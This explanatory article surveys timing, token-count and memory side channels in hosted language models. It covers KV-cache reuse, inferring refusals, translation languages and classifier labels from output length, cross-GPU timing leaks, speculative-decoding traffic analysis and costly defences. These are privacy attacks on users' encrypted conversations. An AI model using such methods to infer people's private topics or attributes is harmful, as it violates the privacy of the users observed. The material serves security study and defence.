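# What Timing and Compute Side Channels Reveal About Language Model Internal Processing

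## How a language model's work shows in its timing and token counts

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in return. Most people use one over the internet, on a company's servers, and encryption hides the words on the way. Encryption does not hide how long the reply takes, how much data comes back, or how much electricity the servers draw. All of these vary with what the model is doing, so someone who can read neither the text nor the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can still learn something about its work.

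In computer security, a side channel is an observable property, such as time or size, that unintentionally reveals information about a computation. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists execution time, memory, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations, and gives cryptographic keys as a typical target.

The classic example comes from web browsing. When a browser loads a page over an encrypted connection, the page's images and scripts arrive in a pattern of sizes and delays that is fairly particular to that page. Miller, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic*, analysed encrypted traffic from more than 6,000 pages on ten large websites and identified the right page within a site 89% of the time. Padding every packet to the same size doesn't prevent this, because timing alone can be enough. Feghhi and Leith (2014),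 in *A Web Traffic Analysis Attack Using Only Timing Information*, used only the times when packets left the user's machine and still identified the website more than 90% of the time over wired and wireless connections, and 58% of the time over the anonymity network Tor.

Language models leak information in a similar way, but the causes are specific to how a server handles their requests. In February 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier collected three studies in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. In these studies, an observer of encrypted traffic could infer a conversation's topic, the user's language, or which of a known set of prompts the user had sent.

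### What happens to a request

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one, though it can be a single character, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy risks. Services count tokens and charge by them.

The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt before writing anything. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel. For each token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens to predict what comes next. Prefill ends when the model produces the first output token.

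The server keeps those keys and values in memory, in the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token, and the computation would grow with the square of the text's length, as Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues explain in *CacheSolidarity* (2026). The server can also keep the cache after finishing the reply. If a later request opens with the same text, the server reuses the stored work, which is called a cache hit, and runs prefill only on the remainder. The match must be unbroken from the first token because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. One changed word near the start of a long prompt therefore prevents the reuse of everything after it. Shared caches create a privacy risk because the later request may come from a different customer.

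After prefill, the model enters decode and writes its output one token at a time, so it normally can't produce token 200 until it has produced token 199. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes prefill as heavy on computation, with the amount depending on the prompt's length, and decode as sequential.

Most chat services stream their replies, sending tokens as the model produces them. According to *Performance and latency*, Microsoft's guide for Azure cloud customers, streaming shortens the wait for the first words but leaves the total time unchanged. Streaming also lets an observer measure a series of arrival times for each reply instead of a single delay.

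### The latency formula

Two quantities describe that series. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. Inter-token latency is the gap between one output token and the next. For a reply of N tokens, Yan and Zhang give:

total latency = time to first token + the sum of the inter-token latencies of tokens 2 to N

Suppose the first token arrives after 0.4 s and every later token takes 20 ms. A 30-token reply, about the length of a polite refusal, takes 0.4 + 29 × 0.02 = 0.98 s. A 500-token reply takes 0.4 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.38 s, and decoding accounts for 96% of that time.

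The numbers are invented, but the 20 ms is realistic. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second on its highest effort setting, or about 18.5 ms per token. The 0.4 s is optimistic for a model like Astra, which took 2.46 s to produce the first token of its answer even on its quickest setting. Artificial Analysis includes any hidden "thinking" in that time.

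In ordinary use, latency depends mostly on the length of the output. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide gives the rule of thumb that halving the output may halve the latency, while halving the prompt may save only 1–5%. The rule fails for very long prompts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on prompts of different lengths. The fitted time to first token rose from 1.32 s at about 50,000 tokens to 17.43 s at about 850,000.

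### Why the timing depends on content

Output length is the most obvious cause of differences in response time. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports a July 2025 test in which commercial services received the same questions and only the number of output tokens varied, from 64 to 1,024. Latency rose with the number of tokens, with some scatter. In real use, the length depends largely on the request, since an essay needs far more tokens than a yes-or-no answer. Some replies require no decoding at all, such as the hard-coded refusal messages that OpenAI suggests developers use.

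Reusing cached work shortens the time to first token, because a cache hit lets the server skip part of prefill. Pennas and colleagues measured hits and misses on models of several sizes and found that the gap between the two widened as the shared opening got longer and as the model got larger. On the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the gap was negligible because recomputing the text took so little time.

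Servers also skip or bundle steps during decode. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so predictable text comes out faster. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys inputs designed to slow a model down. The weak points it lists are also places where running time depends on the input. They include networks that stop early on easy inputs and "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks.

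Hidden reasoning can account for most of a response's delay. Reasoning tokens are tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, its models may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The customer can't read them but pays for them as output. In the formula, they are decode steps with no visible output, so they lengthen the wait before the first visible token. At 20 ms per token, 1,000 reasoning tokens add 20 s.

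The delay before a model answers can track how much the answer matters. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, with rejection as the default if an answer came late. Answers that took more than 400 thinking tokens improved on the default by about ten times as much as answers from the same mode with no thinking tokens. None of the answers that took more than 400 thinking tokens arrived within 2.1 s. The study tested one model on synthetic decisions, so the size of the effect probably won't generalize far.

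### What blurs the signal

Much of the variation in latency is unrelated to the request. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted models, lists queueing, batching by the provider and network delay as influences on total latency, alongside input and output length.

Server load is the main reason response times can mislead an observer about how much work a question took. Barazandeh and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor (GPU) and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The machine's total output tripled, but the speed of each answer in thinking mode roughly halved. The number of tokens the model could generate within a 45-second deadline fell from about 1,500 to about 600, and the share of thinking-mode answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An observer unaware of the load could easily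 have attributed the slowdown to the questions.

Load can also erase a signal completely. Pennas and colleagues found that the time gap between cache hits and misses collapsed as requests came in faster, because delays from queueing and batching (processing several customers' requests together) outgrew the time that reuse saved. A faster GPU also narrowed the gap. Microsoft warns that batching can make short calls wait for longer ones. Its content filters, which screen both prompt and reply, add some delay too.

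Load probably varies with the time of day and the day of the week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) raises the further possibility that a provider under heavy load might shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model. Measurements taken at noon and at midnight may therefore come from slightly different systems.

The network also distorts timing. Feghhi and Leith describe how changes in download rate stretch or squeeze the gaps between packets, how queues bunch packets together, and how a lost packet leaves a gap and slows the packets after it. Most of these effects only add time. A queue, for example, can delay a reply but can't deliver it before it has been computed. Epoch AI therefore analysed its timings under three assumptions about noise, two of which treated contention as a purely positive delay, and checked that its conclusions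 held under all three.

### Who can see what

How much anyone can learn depends heavily on where they stand.

- A customer of the service sees when each request went out and when each piece of the reply came back. The bill helps as well: OpenAI's interface returns counts of input, cached, output and reasoning tokens with every response. All this concerns the customer's own requests, so learning about anyone else takes some shared resource, such as a common cache.
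- A network observer sees the size and timing of encrypted packets but cannot decrypt them. An internet provider is in this position, and so is whoever runs the office Wi-Fi. The view is cruder than the customer's, but it is a view of other people's conversations.
- A co-tenant is another customer whose program runs on the same physical server. It may see none of the traffic. What it can notice is its own work speeding up or slowing down as the neighbours use the shared hardware.
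- The operator runs the service and normally has access to the text, the logs and the hardware readings. It hardly needs a side channel, though timings and counts are cheap to store and it uses them constantly. Azure's monitoring, for instance, records the time to the first response, the time between tokens and the number of tokens read and written.
- An outside auditor wants to check something about the service without running it. Some auditors have only a customer's account. Others may get telemetry, meaning readings that hardware or software reports about its own activity, such as power or utilisation, if the operator agrees or a regulator insists.

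### What they can try to infer

Privacy researchers worry that an observer could learn the topic or language of a user's text, or in bad cases its wording. Other observers care about the model's decision, such as whether it refused or whether it reasoned at length before replying. A network observer might learn that a service refused a request without learning what the request was.

The third target is the model's design, and Epoch AI's work shows how far timing alone can go. In a model with "full attention", every token in the prompt consults all the earlier ones, so the work of prefill includes a part that grows with the square of the prompt's length. Other designs cut that part down. Epoch AI sent commercial models prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, asked for a one-word reply, and fitted the curve

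time to first token = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens and γ measures the curvature. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, γ came out at about 8.0 and 10.4. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 it was −0.2, statistically no different from zero. Claude Opus 5 also looked close to straight, but its timings were too noisy to settle the matter. Epoch AI inferred that full attention contributes much less to long-prompt processing in the Claude models than in OpenAI's.

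That reading of the curves is sensible, but it is still an inference. Timing is only indirect evidence of internal processing, because different causes can produce the same delay. If a reply from the invented service arrives all at once after 10 s, the model may have written 481 tokens at 20 ms each, written 241 on a busy server running at half speed, or reasoned for 450 hidden tokens and then answered in 31. Microsoft similarly warns its customers that "latency without token context isn't actionable" and that a 5-second response of 2,000 tokens is very different from a 5-second response of 50.

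Inferences about a model's design have the same weakness. Epoch AI found that GPT-6.1 Sol took about a second longer than GPT-6 Sol to start replying to a 50,000-token prompt, but started 2.3 seconds sooner at 850,000 tokens. A new attention design, different hardware, or a change in how the servers divide up long prompts could each explain this, and the timings alone don't distinguish between them.

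### How studies score a guess

Most side-channel experiments end with a detector that sorts observations into classes, such as refused and answered. Accuracy is a poor way to score a detector when the classes differ in size. If a model refuses 50 out of 1,000 requests, a detector that always guesses "answered" is right 95% of the time but never identifies a refusal. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024) describes this problem in general terms.

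Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of each class that the detector identifies correctly, as defined in scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*. A detector that labels every request as answered gets 100% of the answered requests and 0% of the refusals, so it scores 50%, which is chance for two classes. One that correctly identifies 40 of the 50 refusals and 855 of the 950 answers scores (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. The chance level drops with more classes. Picking one prompt out of 50 at random succeeds 2% of the time, so 24% on that task would be a strong result, even though it is well below chance for two classes.

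Many detectors give each case a score and let the user choose the score above which a case counts as positive. The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A refusal detector with an AUC of 0.9 scores a random refusal above a random answer nine times in ten.

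The AUC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, which makes results comparable between studies but can also make a detector look better than it is. When positive cases are rare enough, most of a good detector's alarms can be false. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a medical study, notes that a model can have a high AUC and still be wrong about many of the cases it ranks highest, and it reports a second measure alongside AUC for this reason.

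## Experiments on output length and refusals

A model takes longer to write a long answer than a short fixed refusal, so its response time can reveal whether it refused. On the invented service, a 500-token answer takes about ten times as long as a polite refusal, so anyone who can time the responses can tell them apart without reading them.

Refusals are one example of what output length can reveal. According to *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024), any private fact is at risk if changing it measurably changes the number of tokens the model writes. They tested two such facts, the target language of a translation and the label a model assigns to a text.

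### Languages and labels

The language leaks because tokenizers, which split text into tokens, use more tokens for some languages than for others. With a tokenizer built mainly for English, a language with little training data can need up to 13 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues assumed an observer who knows the source language and sees the lengths of the encrypted input and output. They combined two ratios: output bytes per token and output bytes per input byte.

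With exact token counts and 50 translations from the same user, their guesses had an average precision (the share of guesses that were right) of 82.5% on Tower, a translation model built on Llama 2. On two older multilingual models, M2M100 and MBart50, it was 77.3% and 80.6%. Random picks among the ten to twelve candidate languages would be right 8–10% of the time. With a single translation, precision on Tower was 48%. Precision also varied widely by language. It was 100% for Chinese, Russian and Korean on Tower and lowest for the Romance languages, partly because the method confused them with each other.

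In a test over a network, Zhang and colleagues used response times instead of token counts. A client in Ohio sent requests to models on an Amazon server in Oregon, and precision barely changed, at 83.2% for Tower, 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50. This is good evidence that response time can substitute for token count, but the conditions were easy because the server handled one request at a time and other customers' requests could not delay the responses.

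The second experiment used classifiers that choose one of two labels and then explain the choice. Models tend to write longer explanations for one label than for the other. On 12 such tasks, the open model Gemma2-9B leaked its label with an average precision of 63–67% (chance is 50%) when the worked examples in the prompt had equally long explanations for both labels. Precision rose by about 15 points when the examples exaggerated the model's tendency. Prompts of this kind gave the highest figures, on a subset of five tasks: 72.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, 82.9% for Gemma2-9B, 86.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 93.1% for GPT-4o mini. On one of the 12 tasks, the explanations hardly differed in length, and precision stayed near 50%.

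GPT-4o was also the only commercial service in the study, and timing it was much harder. On the researchers' own machine, the correlation between token count and generation time was at least 0.987 for every model. For GPT-4o over the internet, it was 0.37. The time per token varied more than twofold even without the extreme outliers. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of this variation to the servers, since network delay varied by only about 30%. After correcting for server load, they could still infer the label with an average precision of 74.7% over five days. So a weak link between time and length can be enough to reveal the label when there are only two labels and their output lengths differ a lot.

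### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

A refusal can come from the model, which writes a reply declining the request, or from a filter around the model, which blocks the request or the reply. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counted the two separately for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. When the task called for text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini 2.5's came from the surrounding system, which returned an error message or no output. When the task called for an image, all refusals from both came from the surrounding system.

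In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and a safety filter returned an error in only 2% of cases. They write that such an error is in some ways a "maximally bare refusal".

The two kinds of filter should produce different response times. A filter that screens the prompt can reject it before the model writes anything, so the error could arrive sooner than even a one-line refusal. A filter that screens the finished reply acts only after the model has generated it, so the block could take as long as a full answer while returning almost no text. An observer who measured only time would probably mistake the block for an answer.

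*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured how long 33 filters from 17 developers take to screen text. Some were small classifiers trained for moderation, and others were general models instructed to judge the text. Qwen3Guard-8B, a specialised system, was the most accurate at screening prompts and took 0.19 s per prompt. The two general models whose accuracy was not significantly different took 0.43 s and 0.72 s. For screening replies, the leading systems took between 0.13 s (Qwen3Guard-8B) and 1.12 s (GPT-5.2). Filters that ran on the researchers' own hardware took 2 to about 100 ms per prompt when they processed prompts in batches.

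These delays don't show that an outsider can read a filter's decision. Waibl and colleagues called the filters directly and knew exactly when each check began and ended. In a deployed service, a check that runs before every reply delays allowed and blocked requests alike. The delay is also small compared with the rest of the wait. At 0.19 s, it is as long as the invented service needs for about ten tokens. To show a leak, researchers would have to time a working service from outside and compare the timings with a record of the filter's decisions, which Waibl and colleagues didn't attempt.

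### Reading a refusal from the next GPU

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of refusals. In the test, a co-tenant rents one GPU in a server while a language model runs on another. The co-tenant only measures how long its own GPU takes to read its own data from the server's main memory. It sends the model nothing and sees none of its traffic.

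The signal exists because the two GPUs share main memory. When a model is too large for its GPU, a server can keep part of it in main memory and move data back and forth as the model runs, which is called offloading. The model's writes to main memory then compete with the co-tenant's reads and slow them slightly. Song and colleagues trace much of the effect to address translation, the lookups the host performs before a GPU can reach a page of memory, because writes spread over many pages need many lookups. On one machine, the signal vanished when the researchers turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

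The slowdown is tiny. On one workstation it was about 6 nanoseconds on reads that took 872 nanoseconds. Averaged over half-second windows, though, it distinguished when the model was writing from when it was idle with an AUC of 0.888. The duration of the slowdown can then be used to estimate how much the model wrote.

On a larger server, when the researchers fixed the length of each output in advance, the rank correlation between estimated and true length was about 0.99. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the outputs in exactly the right order. The correlation ranged from 0.95 to 0.998 across five models from three families, with half a billion to 14 billion parameters, and reached 0.996 with a second, independently written serving program.

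When the model could stop on its own, the correlation fell to 0.71–0.80. Outputs in that test ranged from 7 to 256 tokens, and about two thirds hit the 256-token cap. This result is the more realistic of the two, but it provides little evidence about long answers.

These correlations all exclude runs in which the method could not tell where one request ended and the next began. On the three larger models, the method worked in six of nine runs. It could not separate requests that were simultaneous or a second or less apart, which is a serious restriction because busy services process many requests at once. On most of the models, duration was no better than a coarse measure of GPU activity at sorting outputs into short, medium and long. Song and colleagues therefore claim only that the channel carries information about output length, not that it beats simpler signals.

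For refusals they used the same measurement and labelled short replies as refused. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Usable runs | Balanced accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 reported | 95.5% | 44 prompts, evenly split |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 of 3 | 65% and 82% | In the third run, the method split single replies into several |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 3 | about 50% | Replies differed greatly in length, but the method failed anyway |
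| Mistral-7B | none | no signal | The model refused 2 of 22 prompts and answered the rest at full length |

The headline result, 95.5% accuracy, is the least representative one. It comes from 42 correct guesses out of 44 in a single run, on a model far smaller than any that a commercial chat service would use. Accuracy was clearly lower with the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The attack failed on both Mistral and Llama. Mistral's answers and refusals took about the same time, so there was no difference to detect. The attack failed on Llama even though answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than refusals, which should be easy to detect. In two of the three Llama runs, the method failed to separate the requests, and the third run performed at chance. A large difference in length is therefore necessary for this attack but not sufficient.

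Even the most accurate detector would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where refusals are much rarer than in a balanced test. If a model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, as in the earlier example, a detector that classifies 95.5% of each class correctly would catch about 48 refusals but also flag about 43 ordinary answers, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. At 82% accuracy, about four in five would be false.

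### Where the channel failed

Song and colleagues then tried a setup closer to commercial practice. They served a model with 7 billion parameters using vLLM, a widely used serving program, and LMCache, an add-on that moves the KV cache to main memory. They tested it with mostly cache hits, with only cache misses, with 48 requests at once, and with a cache small enough to force constant rewriting. In every case the AUC for telling an active model from an idle one was between 0.495 and 0.497, which is chance. An observer who can't tell whether the model is running can't use this signal to learn whether it refused. The AUC for telling cache hits from misses was also near chance, at 0.522.

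The likely reason is that this software writes to main memory in short bursts of about 16 ms, separated by long gaps. In a synthetic test, no signal appeared when traffic averaged less than about 2 gigabytes per second. Above that, the signal grew stronger as the traffic became steadier. Song and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the leaking and non-leaking servers ran on different machines and the synthetic test was run only once. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that a leak requires more than a shared server. The neighbour's model must write to main memory heavily and steadily, and the memory system must also be under load, though an attacker could create that load, with some drawbacks.

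Cheap deployments that keep model weights in main memory may well meet these conditions, but the researchers found no evidence that a standard vLLM server with LMCache does.

### Short replies and longer refusals

These experiments all measure only whether a reply is short, which indicates a refusal only if the model refuses briefly and answers everything else at length. Song and colleagues chose prompts for which that was roughly true of some models. Real users also ask for a translation of one word or the capital of a country, and those answers are as short as any refusal. Adding such requests to the test would almost certainly lower the accuracy.

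Refusals are getting longer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse outright. The new method multiplies a reply's safety by its helpfulness, so a bare refusal scores low even though it is perfectly safe. The model scores higher by explaining why it won't help and offering a harmless alternative.

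One example in the paper shows how much this can lengthen a refusal. When asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic device from a distance, the older model o3 refused in eight words. GPT-5 used about 160 words to decline a differently worded request for the same information, including advice on safety standards and two offers of other help. The example was picked to illustrate the method, and the paper has no statistics on length or timing. Still, someone measuring only response time could easily mistake a refusal twenty times as long for an ordinary answer.

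The trend extends beyond OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to steer models towards constructive refusals, describes a growing body of work on refusals that include explanations and safer alternatives. Li and colleagues found that most of the 16 models they tested gave ethical reasons when they refused, and that the models softened refusals mainly by offering or providing alternatives. They recorded the content of refusals but not their length, so their results don't show how much the timing gap has shrunk.

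The move to explained refusals probably weakens the signal, though perhaps not equally for every request, and the Mistral result shows the effect of losing the length gap. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still disengage and refuse courteously when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, so the most incriminating requests may still get the shortest replies. A filter's error message also stays short regardless of how the model behind it is trained to refuse. A reasoning model may generate a long chain of reasoning before a one-line refusal, which would make total response time a less reliable signal.

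Song and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only one so far that tries to infer refusals from timing and checks the guesses against what the model did. In the nearest work on encrypted traffic, *Whisper Leak* (2025) tries to recognise a prompt's topic instead. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified 71% of adversarial prompts from the response traffic alone, but did not test whether the model had refused them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system that explains which rules a user's text has broken may write more when there are more violations, and so leak their number, but they did not test this. Nobody seems to have run the most important test, which is to time explained refusals on a current commercial model.

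### Defences and their costs

The obvious defence is to make every reply look equally long. Zhang and colleagues estimated the overhead for translation, where the service would delay fast replies until they matched the slowest language. This would add 93% to the average response time on Tower, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages, and about 13% on M2M100 and MBart50. The service would also have to pad the text, by 67% on Tower and 108% on the other two, because the number of bytes also reveals the language.

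The same approach could require a longer delay for refusals, since the gap is wider. On the invented service, hiding a 30-token refusal among 500-token answers would require delaying it by more than 9 s. This could hide the refusal from someone watching the network, but not from a co-tenant, who would still notice that the GPU had stopped generating after the first second.

Asking the model for a fixed length adds much less overhead but is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" on three of the classification tasks that leaked most. The precision of the guesses fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o, but the change did not help on Gemma2-9B, where precision went from 79.3% to 80.3%. They also propose tokenizers that treat languages more evenly, which would remove the cause of the translation leak, but an existing model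 would usually need retraining from scratch to use one.

The best defence against the cross-GPU channel is to keep customers who don't trust each other on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory. In a controlled test, a neighbour slowed the co-tenant's reads by 336 billionths of a second when they shared a controller, but by only 0.3 billionths when they didn't. Separating customers this way leaves less freedom in placing them on machines and may slow memory access for some of them, but Song and colleagues haven't measured either effect.

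Their other defence has the model's server touch a constant amount of memory whatever it is doing. With 256 mebibytes of padding, the balanced accuracy of an attacker who had adapted to the defence fell from 96% to 47%, no better than chance. The defence needs extra memory and the bandwidth to keep using it, and its effect on speed and energy use is unknown. The attacker in this test also had to tell large memory transfers from small ones, whereas the refusal attack relies on how long the activity lasts. To hide a refusal, the padding would presumably have to continue after the model had finished writing, which would bring back much of the overhead of making every reply equally long.

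## Experiments on speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. The text arrives in bursts whose sizes depend on the wording, so an observer can measure a series of burst sizes as well as the length of the reply. An observer who has recorded the bursts for a set of likely questions can often recognise which of them a user has asked.

### Drafting and checking

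The speed-up works because checking is faster than writing. A model can check several tokens that already exist in one pass, in little more time than it needs to write one. The steps are:

1. The small "draft" model writes a few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all of them in a single pass and compares each with its own prediction for that position.
3. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, and throws away the rest.
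4. The large model adds one token of its own, either in place of the rejected one or, if it accepted everything, at the end. Then the small model starts drafting again.

The large model checks every drafted token and can reject it, so the speed-up needn't reduce output quality. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, put the usual speed-up at two to five times. The technique is also easy to switch on. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM among the serving programs with built-in support.

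Suppose the small model drafts four tokens per pass. The pass yields five tokens if the large model accepts all four, but only one if it rejects the first. A 100-token reply therefore takes between 20 and 100 passes, or 1 to 5 s at 50 ms per pass.

Most text falls in between. If every drafted token had the same chance p of matching, the average number of tokens per pass would be

1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴

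The 1 is the large model's own token. The second drafted token counts only if it and the first both match, which has probability p², and so on. With p = 0.9, a pass yields 4.1 tokens on average, so the reply takes about 24 passes, compared with about 52 when p = 0.5.

In real text, p changes from word to word. A small model can easily continue a count from 1 to 100 or finish a stock phrase, but it is unlikely to guess the next number in a random list. The passes might yield 5, 5, 2, 1 and 4 tokens, a sequence that depends on the wording of the reply. An observer may see it as uneven delays or uneven packet sizes, depending on how the server sends the tokens.

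### What the delays gave away

Carlini and Nasr (2024) were the first to show, in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, that such speed-ups leak information across a network. They tested five speed-ups, including speculative decoding and several related methods, on open models. The observer could see only the arrival times of encrypted packets. All replies had the same length limit so that the observer couldn't rely on length.

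All five methods leaked information about the request. The observer could almost always tell a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers. In a more realistic test, a simulated user asked for either medical advice or coding help. After several turns of conversation, the observer identified the topic with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

Carlini and Nasr then looked for the same effect in commercial models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote easy and hard text at the same speed. The preview version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote easy text 10% faster than hard text, and the April 2024 release wrote it twice as fast. They could tell the two number requests apart with 94.7% accuracy on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tried. On Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was only 60% at first, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several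 tokens in one packet. It reached 100% once they used the packet sizes to correct for this.

They also tested the ChatGPT website, using both packet sizes and delays. From a single message, they distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy on GPT-4 and 82% on GPT-4o. They identified the user's language from ten options with 49% and 48% accuracy, respectively, compared with 10% by chance.

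The commercial results are good evidence that the speed of these services depended on the text, but weaker evidence about speculative decoding, since neither company had said which methods it used and Carlini and Nasr did not try to identify them. However, partway through counting, an OpenAI model began to produce one slow token followed by two very fast ones, which looks like drafting.

For some models, the patterns also went out of date. Over a month, an observer trained on the first day remained as accurate on the Claude models but became gradually less accurate on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, its accuracy suddenly dropped to chance at the end of the month, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. All these models are now old, and the figures can't be applied to current ones.

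### Counting tokens instead of timing them

Wei and colleagues looked at how many tokens each pass produced. They imagined a patient asking a medical chatbot one of 50 questions. A network observer had already recorded the packet sizes of the replies to all 50 and had to match a new reply to one of the questions. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

They tested four schemes, which differ in where the drafts come from. The results depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token:

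| Scheme | Source of the drafts | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Stored text that matches the reply so far | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A separate small model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from the model's earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

At a high temperature, the same question gets a differently worded reply each time, so the recordings match less well. This barely affected REST, because its drafts are right more often and its patterns are more stable.

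The EAGLE result comes from the most realistic test, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ran under vLLM on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. For comparison, Wei and colleagues tried Carlini and Nasr's approach, which uses arrival times, on the same connection. It identified the right question only 14.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the approach using packet sizes.

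The gap is so wide because a busy network changes when a packet arrives but not how many tokens the server put in it. Packet size is an imperfect measure of the number of tokens because words differ in length, but the two had a correlation of 0.75 in a test with LADE. Under a simulated heavy load, the figure for arrival times was even lower, at 6.4%, while the figure for packet sizes stayed at 77.6%.

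The second comparison is less impressive than it looks because the simulation changed the time per pass but not the packet sizes, so the size-based figure could hardly have moved. The server in this test also sent the tokens of each pass separately, so the researchers had to add up packets that arrived close together. Real congestion could bunch packets from different passes and make that count less accurate. Gu and colleagues sensibly class the method as traffic analysis in which timing plays a part. They also say it is over 90% accurate on vLLM deployments, but in the detailed results only the research prototypes scored that high.

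Accuracy depends more on the list of 50 known questions than on the network. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, accuracy fell to at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, the observer had recorded questions about 50 common diseases without knowing what the patient might ask. A guess counted as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the one the patient asked about. The observer was right 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guesses. This leak could be serious for a patient, but it falls far short of revealing the conversation.

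### Leaking the stored text

REST carries a second risk, from customers of the service. It drafts by looking up stored text, so a customer who receives several drafted tokens together knows that those words are in the store. A company that stores its own documents or other users' conversations there could therefore expose them.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a store of 120,000 conversations. They recovered between 70,000 and 200,000 different sequences in three hours, depending on what they asked the model to write. Their best approach recovered more than 25 tokens per second. The conversations came from a public dataset, so the test exposed no confidential text. The risk applies only to services that draft from confidential text, and they can avoid it by putting only public or anonymised text in the store.

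### Telling two inputs apart

An attack's accuracy depends on the questions in the test, so low accuracy doesn't prove that a service is safe. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter standard from cryptography, indistinguishability. In the cryptographic version, an attacker picks two messages, a coin toss decides which one gets encrypted, and the attacker has to say which it was. The encryption passes if no practical attacker can do noticeably better than guessing.

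For a language model service, this means that the traffic for any two inputs must look alike, even if the attacker chose them to be as different as possible. The service fails if an observer can reliably tell even one pair apart. GPT-3.5 had already failed by that standard, since an observer could distinguish the two number requests with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The standard is strict because it makes no allowance for length. Encryption is normally allowed to produce longer ciphertexts for longer messages. Without that allowance, a chat service would fail even with speculative decoding switched off, because its replies differ in length.

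Soleimani and colleagues showed that real services leak private information through encrypted traffic. They inferred the sizes of individual tokens and whether an optimisation such as speculative decoding had produced them. They then used this information to predict private attributes of users in medical and financial applications, with 71–92% accuracy on vLLM and 50–90% on ChatGPT. How the lower figures compare with chance depends on how many possible values each attribute had.

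A later test suggests that ChatGPT's leak may have had less to do with drafting. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation was about, using only the number of tokens that arrived together. They were right 61–78% of the time on vLLM with speculative decoding. On DeepSeek's API, which uses a related method called multi-token prediction, they were right 73% of the time for medical topics and 54% for legal ones. On the GPT-4o API they were right 10–11% of the time, which is chance.

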